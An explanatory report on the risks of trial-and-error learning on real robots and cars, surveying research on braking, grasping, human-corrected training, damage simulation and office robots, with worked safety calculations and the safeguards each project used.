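# Learning by trial on real robots and in real traffic: risks, safeguards and testing

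## What learning on a live system means and why its mistakes are costly

Learning on a live system means letting a physical machine, such as a robot arm, walking robot, drone or car, act in the real world and using the results to improve the software that controls it. The system counts as live because its errors have real effects, from a stripped gear to an injured pedestrian. Engineers accept that risk because they cannot fully model some things in advance, such as how a worn tyre grips wet asphalt or what a person standing at the kerb will do next.

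The standard method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps those that earn more reward. It became well known through video games, where losing a game wastes only a little computer time. Much the same method can train a robot or a car, but a failed attempt may then damage the machine or kill someone.

### A car that learns to brake

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to brake for a pedestrian who might step into the road. Ten times a second, the program reads the car's speed and the pedestrian's position relative to it, then picks one of four actions: no braking, or braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 metres per second squared (the last is roughly as hard as a car can brake on a dry road). The rule that turns the readings into an action is called the policy. Here it is a neural network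 with five hidden layers, whose choices are close to guesses before training.

The reward is a score that the designers attach to every step, and here it consists only of deductions. The deduction for braking is proportional to the speed lost and is much larger when the pedestrian is far away. With the team's settings, slowing by 1 m/s loses 6.5 points at 80 metres and 0.2 at 10 metres. Hitting the pedestrian loses a little over 100 points, slightly more at higher speed, and any approach within 3 metres of a crossing pedestrian counts as a hit. The car becomes reckless if the penalty for a collision is too small, and stops at every kerb if the penalty for early braking is too small.

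For each situation, the program estimates the total future reward that each of the four actions would bring. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the best estimate for the situation that followed. Over many encounters, the 100-point loss for a collision lowers the estimates for the actions that led to it, including those taken seconds earlier, when braking would still have helped. Training settled after about 2,000 encounters. The team then ran 10,000 tests for each amount of warning. The car avoided every collision when it had more than 1.5 seconds of warning. With less, some runs ended in collisions, which the team's analysis found full braking could not have prevented.

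Learning by trial requires exploration, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. A car that always took the action it currently rated highest might keep braking hard at 40 metres and never find the pattern that Chae and colleagues show in one of their runs: gentle braking from about 20 metres, firmer braking closer in, and a stop about 5 metres short. Writing about Google's legged robots in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, Yang (2022) points out that effective training covers a large range of states and actions, many of them unsafe for the robot. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that every action is partly an experiment as long as nobody knows exactly how the machine will respond.

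### How small risks accumulate

A simple way to explore is to follow the policy most of the time and act at random in a small share of decisions. Suppose a machine makes 10 decisions a second and 1% of them are random. It then makes 36,000 decisions an hour, of which 360 are random. If one random action in 10,000 is dangerous, the machine takes a dangerous action about every 28 hours on average. A test car on the road for eight hours a day would reach 28 hours of driving on its fourth day. A hundred such cars driving at once would together take a dangerous action about every 17 minutes.

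The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and the true figure would depend on the surroundings. Braking as hard as possible for a tenth of a second slows a car by about 1 m/s. On an empty road this causes only a jolt, but it might be more serious with a lorry close behind.

Reducing exploration has limited benefit. At 0.1% random actions, the average wait grows to 280 hours, but the machine gathers new experience at a tenth of the rate, so the number of dangerous actions per useful discovery stays roughly the same. The calculation also omits the policy's own mistakes, which are probably the larger danger early in training, because the action the policy rates highest is then little better than a random one.

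### What a simulator has and the world lacks

Chae and colleagues could drive a car at a pedestrian tens of thousands of times because both were simulated and every run began from a clean start. Engineers call returning a machine and its surroundings to a starting state a reset, and in a simulator it takes no work. A simulator can also start the machine anywhere, which Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) use in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* to train a safety controller on a wide variety of situations. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, that current simulators run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and can repeat an experiment exactly.

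A real robot that falls over often needs someone to stand it up again. Vignola and colleagues, who tried their method on a remote-controlled model race car, list the need for manual resets among its limitations. Errors that no reset can undo are worse. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that conventional reinforcement learning algorithms assume a machine can eventually get from any state to any other, and that this assumption fails in many practical applications. A car in a ditch cannot drive itself back onto the road, and no reset can undo a bystander's injury.

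The harm an error does depends heavily on kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. For a robot arm, the relevant mass is its effective mass, the inertia a person would feel at the point and in the direction of contact. Effective mass changes with the arm's posture. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg moving at 1.5 m/s has about 6 joules of kinetic energy. A 1,800 kg car at 40 km/h has about 111,000 joules, nearly 20,000 times as much.

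Only part of that energy goes into the person. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) works through the formula behind an international specification for robots that share a workspace with people. If a machine of mass m moving at speed v strikes a body part of mass M that is free to recoil, the energy that compresses the tissue is ½ × mM/(m + M) × v². The specification sets M at 75 kg for the thigh, because a standing person's legs cannot move out of the way without the rest of the body. With that value, the arm delivers about 5.3 joules and the car about 4,400, so the ratio falls to roughly 840. This is a crude model of a car crash, since it treats the car and pedestrian as two weights joined by a spring and ignores what happens when the pedestrian lands. A person pinned against a wall cannot recoil, so nearly all the energy goes into the tissue.

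Designers can lower these numbers for a robot arm by making it lighter or slower. A car must be heavy enough to carry people and fast enough to keep up with traffic, so its safeguards have to prevent the collision itself.

### Why a limit on average harm still permits accidents

Researchers usually write the demand for safety into the learning task as a constraint. Beside the reward, the designers define a cost, for instance 1 for every collision, and set a limit d. The constrained learning problem is to find the policy π with the highest expected reward R(π) whose expected cost C(π) stays within the limit:

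maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Both quantities are averages over all possible episodes, so a policy can respect the limit and still have accidents. With a cost of 1 per collision and a limit of 0.01 per trip, a car that crashes once in 100 trips meets the limit exactly. Measuring the cost in joules, as Vignola and colleagues did for their race car's collisions with an obstacle, takes severity into account, but the limit still applies only to the average. Under a limit of 10 joules per trip, a car that nudges a kerb with 10 joules on every trip is as acceptable as one that has a 100,000-joule crash every 10,000 trips. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues raise the related objection that when the cost is a running score of how close the machine is to danger, moments far from danger can offset a dangerous one in the sum.

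One of the stricter formulations, among the seven that Wachi and colleagues catalogue, limits the probability that the machine enters an unsafe state at any time during an episode. This is closer to what most people mean by "it hardly ever crashes", but they describe it as quite challenging to solve directly. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that this limit is related to a limit on expected cost but not equivalent to it. If the cost counts unsafe moments, holding the expected count to 0.01 also holds the probability of an unsafe episode to at most 1%. Holding that probability to 1% does not guarantee an expected count of 0.01, because one bad episode may contain fifty unsafe moments.

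The strictest version requires every step to stay within the limit with probability 1. Vignola and colleagues state that no policy can be certified as safe in this sense without some prior knowledge of how the machine behaves. Drones and robot arms that learn within calculated safety limits depend on such knowledge.

Many standard algorithms satisfy the constraint only once learning has converged, and may break it before then. A simulated car can exceed its limit repeatedly during training without hurting anyone, but a real car learning in traffic could endanger people from the first day.

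Penalties have a more awkward problem. The braking car's 100-point deduction, for example, doesn't affect the policy until the car has hit someone. Collisions were so rare among the car's stored experiences that training was unstable and the policy never settled. Chae and colleagues had to add a separate store for up to 1,000 collision records, which they called a trauma memory, and mix 10 of these with 32 ordinary records in every training batch. This works in a simulator, but on a real street the car would have to hit people to fill the store.

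Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude from a review of earlier work that penalties make mistakes rarer but do not rule them out. Designers can attach the penalty to an earlier event, such as a near miss or an intervention (when a person or a backup controller takes control from the policy). A car that learns on a real road with a driver ready to take over needs a penalty of this kind.

### What simulation and recordings can replace

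Developers can train a policy in simulation, where its mistakes injure no one, and let only the finished version operate near people. Much of robotics now works this way. Aljalbout and colleagues cite racing drones, trained largely in simulation, that beat human champions. Recordings of real driving also help. Vignola and colleagues used them to give their race car a first policy, so its live attempts did not begin from guesswork. Makers of self-driving software can replay a recorded junction to a new version and check what it detects and what it would do.

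However, recorded traffic cannot react to the new version. If the new version brakes where the old one did not, the log does not show how the driver behind would have responded. Logs of careful driving also contain very few crashes.

Simulators do react, but only as their makers programmed them to. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's scores in the two. The reality gap comes mostly from ordinary physical effects: real joints flex, friction varies with speed, parts wear, and a sagging battery weakens the motors. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots that handle objects, rates such errors in dynamics as harder to remove than errors in appearance. Many simulators simplify contact between objects to save computing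 time, and the resulting motion can look right but be physically wrong.

Reinforcement learning makes simulator errors more harmful because it will learn behavior that earns reward only through them. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites earlier work in which navigation policies took shortcuts through space that should have been impassable. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that moving such a policy onto real hardware can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

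The same navigation paper reports that cruder simulation can improve performance on real robots. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that a simulator cannot copy the world exactly and does not need to, as long as the policy tolerates the differences. One common way to build that tolerance is to vary friction, mass and lighting at random during training.

People are harder to vary convincingly in simulation. The pedestrians in the braking simulation either stay put or cross at 2 to 4 m/s, faster than the normal walking pace of about 1.4 m/s, and none of them hesitates or turns back. Even if the policy brakes well for them, how it will handle real pedestrians remains unknown until someone tests it on a road.

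### Where the learning happens

"Learning on the road" covers several arrangements with different risks. In on-machine learning, the program updates the policy from the machine's own trials while the experiment runs. The risks of exploration apply in full, and the policy keeps changing after engineers have checked it. However, such experiments usually involve only one or a few machines, in a place the researchers chose.

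When developers road-test fixed software, it takes no random actions and its policy does not change during the drive. Its errors come from situations the developers did not foresee or handled badly. After the drive, they study the recordings, retrain or repair the software, and test the next version. Fixed software tends to repeat a mistake whenever the same situation returns, which is bad for other road users but makes the fault easier to find.

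Fleet learning collects data from many machines, retrains the policy centrally and sends the new version to all of them. People who speak of a car that learns as it drives usually mean this process, in which the car records data and the learning takes place later in a data centre. A single test car driving 2,000 hours a year would take 50 years, on average, to reveal a flaw that appears once in 100,000 hours. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, the same flaw would appear about once a day. A fleet therefore reveals rare failures quickly, but only after they have happened on the road, and a faulty update can reach every car at about the same time.

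### Who is watching the road

The danger of a software error in traffic also depends on who is there to catch it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) provides workable definitions in the January 2026 draft of its testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The DMV announced the adoption of new rules that April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

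A test driver sits in the driver's seat of a test vehicle, watches both the road and the automation, and must be able to take over at once. Driver assistance may steer and brake, but it cannot keep driving without a person's constant control or active monitoring. California does not count a car with only these systems as an autonomous test vehicle. The driver of such a car may be an ordinary customer, who is still responsible for watching the road but lacks a test driver's training.

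In driverless operation, nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over. California's driverless testing permit does not require a test driver in the driver's seat, though remote staff may still send the car guidance in situations it cannot handle.

All of these arrangements hold only within an operating domain, which the regulations call an operational design domain. It consists of the area, road types, speeds, weather and times of day that the designers built the system for. A car might run driverless on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h but need a test driver in snow.

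## Robot arms that learn to grasp in the laboratory

Grasping is well suited to learning on a real robot because an arm can practise all day in one spot and check for itself whether each attempt worked. A missed grasp also does little harm, at least when the arm is picking objects such as toys and staplers from a bin.

### Google's banks of arms

For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues ran between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time for two months and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts. Each arm worked over a metal bin of household and office objects, with an over-the-shoulder camera. At first the arms moved at random and picked something up in 10–30% of attempts. This stage produced about half of the data. The team retrained a shared neural network four times during this period and sent each version back to the arms, a small example of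 fleet learning. By the end, the arms succeeded about 70% of the time, although one decision in ten was still random.

The network takes a camera image and a proposed gripper movement, and estimates the probability that making that movement and then closing the gripper will pick something up. Two to five times a second, the control program draws 64 candidate movements at random, keeps the six that the network rates highest, and draws 64 more near those six. After three rounds, it sends the best movement to the arm. In a test on objects the arms had never handled, this method failed in 20 of 100 attempts. A hand-designed system with a depth camera failed in 35, and random grasping failed in 69.

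Two years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used seven arms to collect 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot-hours over four months. The 2016 network had predicted only whether a grasp would succeed if the gripper closed at the end of a movement. QT-Opt estimates the total future reward of each small movement, as the braking car does for its four levels of braking. A successful lift earns 1 point, and each step before the end of the attempt subtracts 0.05, so faster lifts score higher. By taking later rewards into account, the policy learned to break up a block puzzle before grasping a piece, to re-grip a slipping object, and to knock over a ketchup bottle that was easier to pick up lying down.

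Using QT-Opt, the seven arms each made 102 attempts to grasp objects they had not seen in training and succeeded in 96% of them, compared with 78% for the 2016 method. The gap was smaller when one arm had to empty a bin and the objects it removed were not put back. Over the first 30 attempts, QT-Opt succeeded in 76% and the older method in 72%. The last objects were usually small and often stuck in a corner.

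QT-Opt learned to grasp mostly from stored records. A policy trained only on the 580,000 recorded attempts had a success rate of 87%, and training on another 28,000 attempts by the newest policy raised that to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the extra attempts corrected over-optimistic estimates. A policy trained on records may overrate a movement because the records contain nothing like it, and the error shows only when the robot tries the movement.

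The researchers used simulation for prototyping, where up to 1,000 virtual arms could finish a large experiment within hours, but they trained the real arms' policies only on real data. Real grasping needed much more data and time than simulated grasping, which they attributed to visual variety, real physics and properties of the robots that the simulation did not model.

### How the set-up made failure cheap

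Random grasps make up half of the 2016 data and succeeded 10–30% of the time, so that half alone contains roughly 280,000 to 360,000 failed grasps. The arms could fail this often without serious consequences because of how the researchers had arranged the space around them.

The first safeguard was a bounded workspace. Levine and colleagues moved an arm into each corner of the permitted area and recorded the coordinates. The control program rejected any candidate movement that would end outside that area, so a bad estimate from the network could send the gripper to the wrong part of the bin but not into the wall. Kalashnikov and colleagues also imposed hard limits to keep the arms from hitting their surroundings. The limits reduced performance somewhat because the arms could not reach objects that rolled into certain corners.

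These bounds explain how QT-Opt could explore so freely, since the danger of exploration depends on what a machine can do at random as well as how often it does it. In the later stages of training, 20% of QT-Opt's actions were random, twenty times the share in the earlier example of a car that explores. But the random actions were modest: 75% shifted or turned the gripper, 17% opened or closed it, and 8% ended the attempt.

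An arm choosing every small movement at random would have succeeded too rarely to learn anything, so Kalashnikov and colleagues wrote a simple starting routine that picks a random spot, lowers the open gripper, closes it and lifts. It works 15–30% of the time. They add in an appendix that the real arms started instead from a grasping model based on the 2016 work, and that in simulation both starting points led to the same final performance. The learned policy took over data collection once it succeeded half the time.

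Resets were nearly automatic. The arm dropped whatever it had picked up back into the bin, which restored the scene and showed whether the grasp had worked. The program compared pictures of the bin before and after the drop, and a difference meant that the arm had been holding something. The test sometimes missed small objects. Of 28 grasps labelled as failures that Kalashnikov and colleagues examined, 3 had succeeded. The 2016 bins had sloping sides so that objects would not wedge in the corners. People mainly swapped the objects, which for QT-Opt they did every four hours during the working day. The arms ran unattended at night and on weekends.

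The 2016 gripper was also somewhat flexible, which helped with oddly shaped objects but made its hold loose. Its fingers still wore down unevenly over the months. Levine and colleagues describe the workspace limits in detail but do not state a limit on the arm's speed or force.

### Compliant control

Software can give the whole arm a similar softness. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024), in *SRL-VIC*, use this approach, called impedance control, for an arm that feels its way through a maze by touch, a stand-in for laying cable inside a wall. The controller makes the arm behave like a spring and a damper:

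force = K × (distance from target) + D × (difference from target speed)

K is the stiffness and D is the damping. Zhang and colleagues let the policy choose K between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre and place the next target up to 3 cm away along each axis. If a wall stops the arm 3 cm short of its target, the arm presses with 300 × 0.03 = 9 newtons at the lowest stiffness, about the weight of a litre of water, and 30 newtons at the highest. Because each target is set relative to the hand's current position, the distance cannot keep growing while the arm is stuck. A stiff arm with a fixed target behind the wall could push much harder.

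The formula covers steady pressing, but on impact the arm's moving mass adds to the force, so a soft arm that moves quickly can still break things. Zhang and colleagues therefore also end an attempt when the measured force passes a threshold, and they use a recovery policy that takes over when a second network predicts trouble. They trained the system in simulation before moving it to a real arm.

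### Human corrections during training

Inserting a plug into a USB port takes more precision than picking objects out of a bin. An arm moving at random will almost never push the plug into the socket, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. It may also jam the plug against the edge of the socket and get stuck.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a method called HIL-SERL, which puts a person inside the training loop. It works as follows:

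1. An operator steers the arm through the task several times. Later experiments with HIL-SERL typically start from 20 such demonstrations.
2. A success detector, which is a classifier trained to recognise the finished task, supplies the reward.
3. The arm attempts the task by itself while the operator watches. When it gets stuck, wanders off or heads for an obstacle, the operator takes over, steers it out of trouble and hands control back.
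4. The program stores the corrections together with the arm's own attempts.
5. Updates to the policy draw on both the human data and the arm's own data while training continues.

The algorithm can use mixed data in the fifth step because, like QT-Opt, it can learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen. The arm's own failures still matter because they lower the estimates for actions that looked promising but did not work.

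The operator corrects the arm to guide it to the rare states where reward is available and to stop it before it hits something. Preventing collisions is also a test driver's job, but the operator has much longer to react than a test driver does because the arm moves only a centimetre at a time.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that corrections are valuable. It compares HIL-SERL on six tasks with its predecessor SERL, which uses demonstrations but no corrections, and with the paper's own method, AutoSERL, which replaces the operator's corrections with automatic ones. SERL and HIL-SERL each began with 20 demonstrations, and AutoSERL began with one. Nothing in the scene changed position between attempts.

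| Task | HIL-SERL: minutes to 50 out of 50 | AutoSERL: minutes to 50 out of 50 | SERL: successes out of 50 in AutoSERL's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Plug insertion | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hanging a clothes hanger | 48 | 33 | 0 |
| Hanging a correction tape | 60 | 25 | 6 |
| Hanging a spoon | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0 |

On the two insertion tasks and the drawer task, HIL-SERL reached a perfect score with no more training time than SERL, which had 20, 0 and 0 successes respectively. An operator with a hand controller made this large difference. Learning was also much faster than in 2018, when QT-Opt took four months to learn to grasp, though QT-Opt had to handle objects it had never seen, while these arms had to do one thing in one place.

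Succeeding in all 50 trials is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because a policy that fails 5% of the time would still do so in about one test in 13 (0.95 to the power of 50 is 0.077). *ReF-HIL* (2026), a newer method meant to make better use of human correction, starts from 20 demonstrations on each of five real tasks and still has a person correct the arm through a hand controller.

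### Replacing the operator with rules

Liu and colleagues object to the operator's workload because people tire, react inconsistently and cost money for every hour of training. AutoSERL replaces the operator's corrections with geometry derived from a single demonstration.

The program's first rule is meant to keep the gripper near the demonstrated path. A window slides along the path as the attempt proceeds, and the program measures the distance from the gripper to the nearest point in the window. If the distance exceeds 2 cm, the program steers the gripper back to within 5 mm of that point, unless this would mean going backwards along the path. Because the demonstrator kept clear of obstacles, returning to the path usually brings the gripper back into free space.

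The second rule deals with jams. Before training, someone replays the demonstration and marks a safe point to retreat to and a contact point, where the held object is in steady contact with its target. If the gripper progresses less than 5 mm between those points over 20 steps, the program counts it as stuck. It then moves the arm back to the safe point and replays the demonstrated motion up to the contact point.

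Under a third rule, the arm trains without help once it has completed an attempt with fewer than 10 interventions. Without this rule, performance on the drawer task peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined, partly because the policy came to rely on being corrected. With the rule, the arm can improve on the demonstration. In the plug task, the demonstration took 99 steps and the trained policy took 54.

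When Liu and colleagues removed the jam rule but kept the wandering rule, the arm did worse than with no automatic help. Their explanation is that the guidance sometimes brought the arm to places where it nearly got stuck, and then left it to escape by trial and error. Anyone adding a backup controller to a learning machine should check whether the controller leaves the machine in positions that are hard to escape.

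Despite its name, AutoSERL still needs a person to label each attempt as a success or failure, mark the two recovery points and set the thresholds. While learning the insertion tasks, the gripper can move only 3 cm to either side in each horizontal direction and through 17 cm of height, a volume of about 0.6 litres, and can tilt by only about half a degree. Each step moves it at most about a centimetre. These limits probably prevent more damage than the learned behavior does.

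Both correction rules use only position, even though the arm's sensors measure force and the policy receives the readings. A human operator would notice a plug pressed hard against the rim of a socket, or an object that moved into the demonstrated path after the demonstration. The rules trigger a rescue for the plug only after 20 steps without progress, however hard the arm is pressing, and they cannot detect the object.

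### Moving the damage into a simulator

Another approach is to let the arm make its damaging mistakes in simulation. Ordinary simulators are poorly suited to this because their objects don't break, so a policy that would crush a real egg still scores a success.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, add a damage signal to two existing simulators. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with 100 points of health. At each step, the program adds up the contact forces on a part in two groups: F₁, the forces in line with its acceleration, as in a knock or a fall, and F₂, those at right angles to it, as in squeezing. The damage is then

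load = αF₁ + βF₂

damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

The weights α and β set how sensitive the part is to each kind of force, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up above the threshold. For example, a cup with a threshold of 20 and a Λ of 0.5 (both numbers invented) loses 5 points per step under a load of 30 and none under a load of 19. One of the two simulators also models damage from heat and from spilled liquid.

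During training, the program subtracts the damage, multiplied by a weight, from the task reward. As with the braking car, it learns from this penalty only after an accident, but here accidents do no real harm. In one experiment, an existing policy put a cereal box on a shelf that also held fragile objects. Balaji and colleagues adjusted only the random noise from which that policy generates its movements, and the share of attempts that finished the task with every object's health above 95 rose from 13% to 33%. Other tasks improved more. Safe completion rose from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, and from almost 0% to over 80% for a policy trained from scratch to place a plate.

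The team tested two other policies on a real arm, both trained to imitate demonstrations. One learned from demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing the damage signal. For the other, the team removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. Each policy had 20 trials, 10 of shelving and 10 of pouring. Judged by eye, the filtered policy behaved unsafely in 3 trials and the unfiltered one in 15. The signal therefore seems useful for choosing training examples, but the test doesn't show that the improvements from reinforcement learning carry over to real hardware.

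The model also doesn't account for gradual wear. In the model, a load just under the threshold does no damage even after a million repetitions, but the fingers of Google's grippers wore down through ordinary use. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas only approximate the real physics and that users must set the damage parameters by hand. If someone sets the threshold for a glass too high, the policy will learn a grip that breaks real glasses.

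### Training in a learned model of the world

In *SafeDojo* (2026), a team from Peking University and partner institutions replaced the hand-built simulator with a world model, a network that predicts video. Given the current view and the arm's next eight movements, it generates the eight frames that should follow. The policy learns by trial within these predictions. A classifier uses the frames to detect whether the task is succeeding, and another network estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.

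The training sets a limit on cost, in the constrained form described earlier. For each situation, the policy proposes 16 courses of action. The program scores each one for reward and for cost, compares it with the other 15, and strengthens those with a high value of

relative reward − η × relative cost

The weight η rises when the average cost of the 16 courses of action exceeds 0.2 and falls when it is lower. Each one's cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. If the model predicts contact with probability 1 at three steps and 0 at the others, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19, which is below the 0.2 limit. The limit therefore permits some collisions even if every prediction is right. The SafeDojo team notes that meeting the limit in training does not show that the original constraint holds in use.

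The world model needs examples of collisions to learn to predict them, and the team took all of these from an ordinary simulator. For each group of four tasks, they used 750 simulated runs with a collision and 750 without. On the real arms, they used only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to crash a real robot to collect the data.

In simulation, SafeDojo finished the task without touching an obstacle in 53.25% of attempts, compared with 45.00% for the best competing method. When the team moved the obstacles to places not used in training, the lead almost vanished (49.62% compared with 49.50%). On real arms with a box in the way, SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 trials without touching the box, while the next best method completed 18. The team advises caution because it ran only 10 trials per task.

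SafeDojo's main weakness is that it does not account for contact force. Its collision labels are yes or no, so a light brush against a box counts the same as a blow that knocks it off the table. Force is also hard to judge from video, because an arm pressing on a rigid surface with 5 newtons looks much the same as one pressing with 50. The method may therefore suit tasks where the arm should avoid contact altogether better than tasks like plug insertion, where it must make contact and control how hard it pushes. Errors also build up as the model predicts from its own predictions, so it is least reliable for the later parts of a long task.

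### Safety, or a place where failure is cheap?

Google's robot arms ran unattended through nights and weekends while taking random actions, within limits that kept them away from their surroundings. This is evidence that engineers can safely contain a policy that is wrong most of the time. But the limits on movement, the bin and the choice of objects provided that safety, and they would have worked about as well with a policy that never learned anything.

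The success rates show little about how safe the policies are. QT-Opt's reward was zero for both a missed grasp and a crushed object. It also did not discourage knocking over the ketchup bottle, which was useful in a bin but could spill ketchup on a dinner table if the cap were off. Liu and colleagues report only successes and training times, with no counts of collisions or damage.

Where researchers do measure damage, the results can show that a robot completes a task far more often than it does so safely. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a general-purpose robot policy from the chip maker Nvidia, without further training. In simulation, it opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without registering any damage in only 4%. Strict damage settings may account for part of that gap. In SafeDojo's real-arm trials, which don't depend on such settings, one competing method completed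 33 of 50 tasks but only 11 without touching the box.

Even with a 96% success rate, a robot arm that unloads 50 items from a dishwasher each day would fail on two of them on average. An arm picking objects from a bin can simply try again after a failed grasp, but an arm in a kitchen might drop a wine glass, or a knife near someone's foot.

These experiments mostly show that trial-and-error learning works when failures do little damage, and how to limit that damage. The evidence on whether a trained policy avoids harm by itself is limited to 20 to 50 trials per method, and none of those trials tested what happens when a person reaches into the workspace.

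Levine and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on shelves and in narrow spaces because every training grasp was on a flat surface. They argued that robots doing real jobs would collect the best training data, since they would encounter the variety of objects, lighting and wear they had to handle. But robots at work, such as those Google later sent around its offices, aren't confined to a workspace with hand-measured corners, and people walk past them.

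## Robots that learn in offices and homes

In 2021 and 2022, 23 wheeled robots sorted rubbish in three office buildings while people worked around them. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes the project, which Google's robotics researchers ran with Everyday Robots, a company with the same owner. Each waste station had trays for recycling, compost and landfill, and office workers often put things in the wrong one. A robot drove to the station, looked for misplaced objects and tried to move them to the right tray.

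The policy chose once a second whether to move the arm, move the base or end the attempt. An attempt earned 1 point if a misplaced object ended up in the correct tray, and nothing otherwise. The learning algorithm was based on QT-Opt, which came from Google's earlier grasping experiments.

### Simulation, practice stations and working offices

Like the QT-Opt team, Herzog and colleagues started the learning with a simple script. It picked a visible object at random and tried to lift it, succeeding about 20% of the time. They ran the script in simulation and on real robots to produce the first successes to learn from. They then trained on 15 tasks, from lifting any object to full sorting, so that progress on the easy tasks led to occasional success on the hard ones.

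Simulation made it easy to repeat tasks many times, with 5,000 simulator programs running at once. A separate network altered the simulated images to look like pictures from the robots' cameras. Early experiments simulated crisp packets as rigid objects, and the policy immediately stopped trying to handle packets, both in simulation and on real robots, so the team had to simulate packets that bend.

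Most of the real-world experience came from what the team called robot classrooms, where 20 robots at 20 practice stations made about 540,000 attempts in four months. People reshuffled the objects several times a day and labelled each result from images. The offices supplied only 32,500 attempts, about 6% of the real-world total, because robots there had to wait for someone to throw something away and the pandemic had emptied the buildings. The team also recreated the most common office scenes in the classrooms so that the robots could practise them many times.

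After each week of data collection, the team retrained the policy on all the data so far and sent the best new version to the robots. This is fleet learning, so the policy did not change while a robot stood at an office bin, but the next week's version might behave differently.

On nine difficult scenes copied from the offices, the final policy sorted 84% of the misplaced objects. A policy trained only in simulation sorted 67%, and a hand-written script that engineers had spent extra time improving sorted 71%. A vision network helped the final policy by marking each misplaced object with a dot, coloured to show the correct tray. Without those dots, the policy sorted 59%.

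On a standard test scene, the robots did as well in the office buildings (93%) as in the classrooms (92.7%). They did less well on the waste that workers left. Across the deployments, they encountered overflowing trays, spilled liquids and packaging too large to grip. They cut the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52% in the two quieter periods and by 39% in the busiest, when the waste was much more varied. The 53% figure comes from only 15 station visits. The three periods add up to 343 visits, but Herzog and colleagues elsewhere give a total of 3,803 and do not explain the difference.

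### What protected the office staff

The learned policy did not steer the robots through the corridors. A separate navigation system brought each robot to a station, and the policy took over only once it stood in front of the trays. From then on, three safeguards applied:

1. The control program kept the gripper inside a box around and above the trays and did not let it point upwards. It kept the base inside a rectangle in front of the station.
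2. A controller compared each movement with a three-dimensional map of the surroundings, built from the robot's depth sensors. It carried out the movement only up to the point where some part of the robot, other than the fingers, would hit something.
3. All motion stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, roughly the weight of 0.7 litres of water.

These measures probably made injuries unlikely, but each has a gap. A wrist sensor measures forces on the hand, so it would miss a push against the robot's elbow or base. The map covers the elbow and base but exempts the fingers, which have to touch the waste. The fingers are also the parts most likely to touch the hand of someone dropping a cup into a tray. Herzog and colleagues do not report how quickly the map registers a moving person.

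The paper says the safeguards are meant to prevent damage to the robot and its environment, and does not discuss people separately. It gives no count of injuries, near misses or emergency stops, and does not state how fast the arms moved, whether supervisors accompanied the robots, or whether anyone asked the office workers for their consent. The project shows that robots can gather training data in a working office, but the paper provides almost no evidence about how safe this was.

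### Limiting contact or keeping a distance

Factory engineers protect people near a moving robot mainly by limiting how hard it can press or hit, or by making it stop before anyone reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, the specification behind the collision-energy formula given earlier, covered both methods. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, its content is now part of ISO 10218-2, which deals with complete robot installations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025.

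Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force below a threshold for injury or pain. It needs limits on pressure as well as force because the same push does more harm through a smaller area. A force of 50 newtons produces 5 newtons per square centimetre through a 10 cm² pad and 500 through a 0.1 cm² metal edge. The 7-newton stop on Google's robots is similar, but it acts only after contact has begun, and the force can rise further while the arm brakes.

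With speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops when someone comes too close. The basic calculation is:

required distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking travel

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The robot travels 0.10 m in the 0.1 seconds it takes to react, then another 0.15 m in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds, so the two must be at least 0.89 m apart when the robot detects the person. Designers then add allowances for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach before the sensor detects it.

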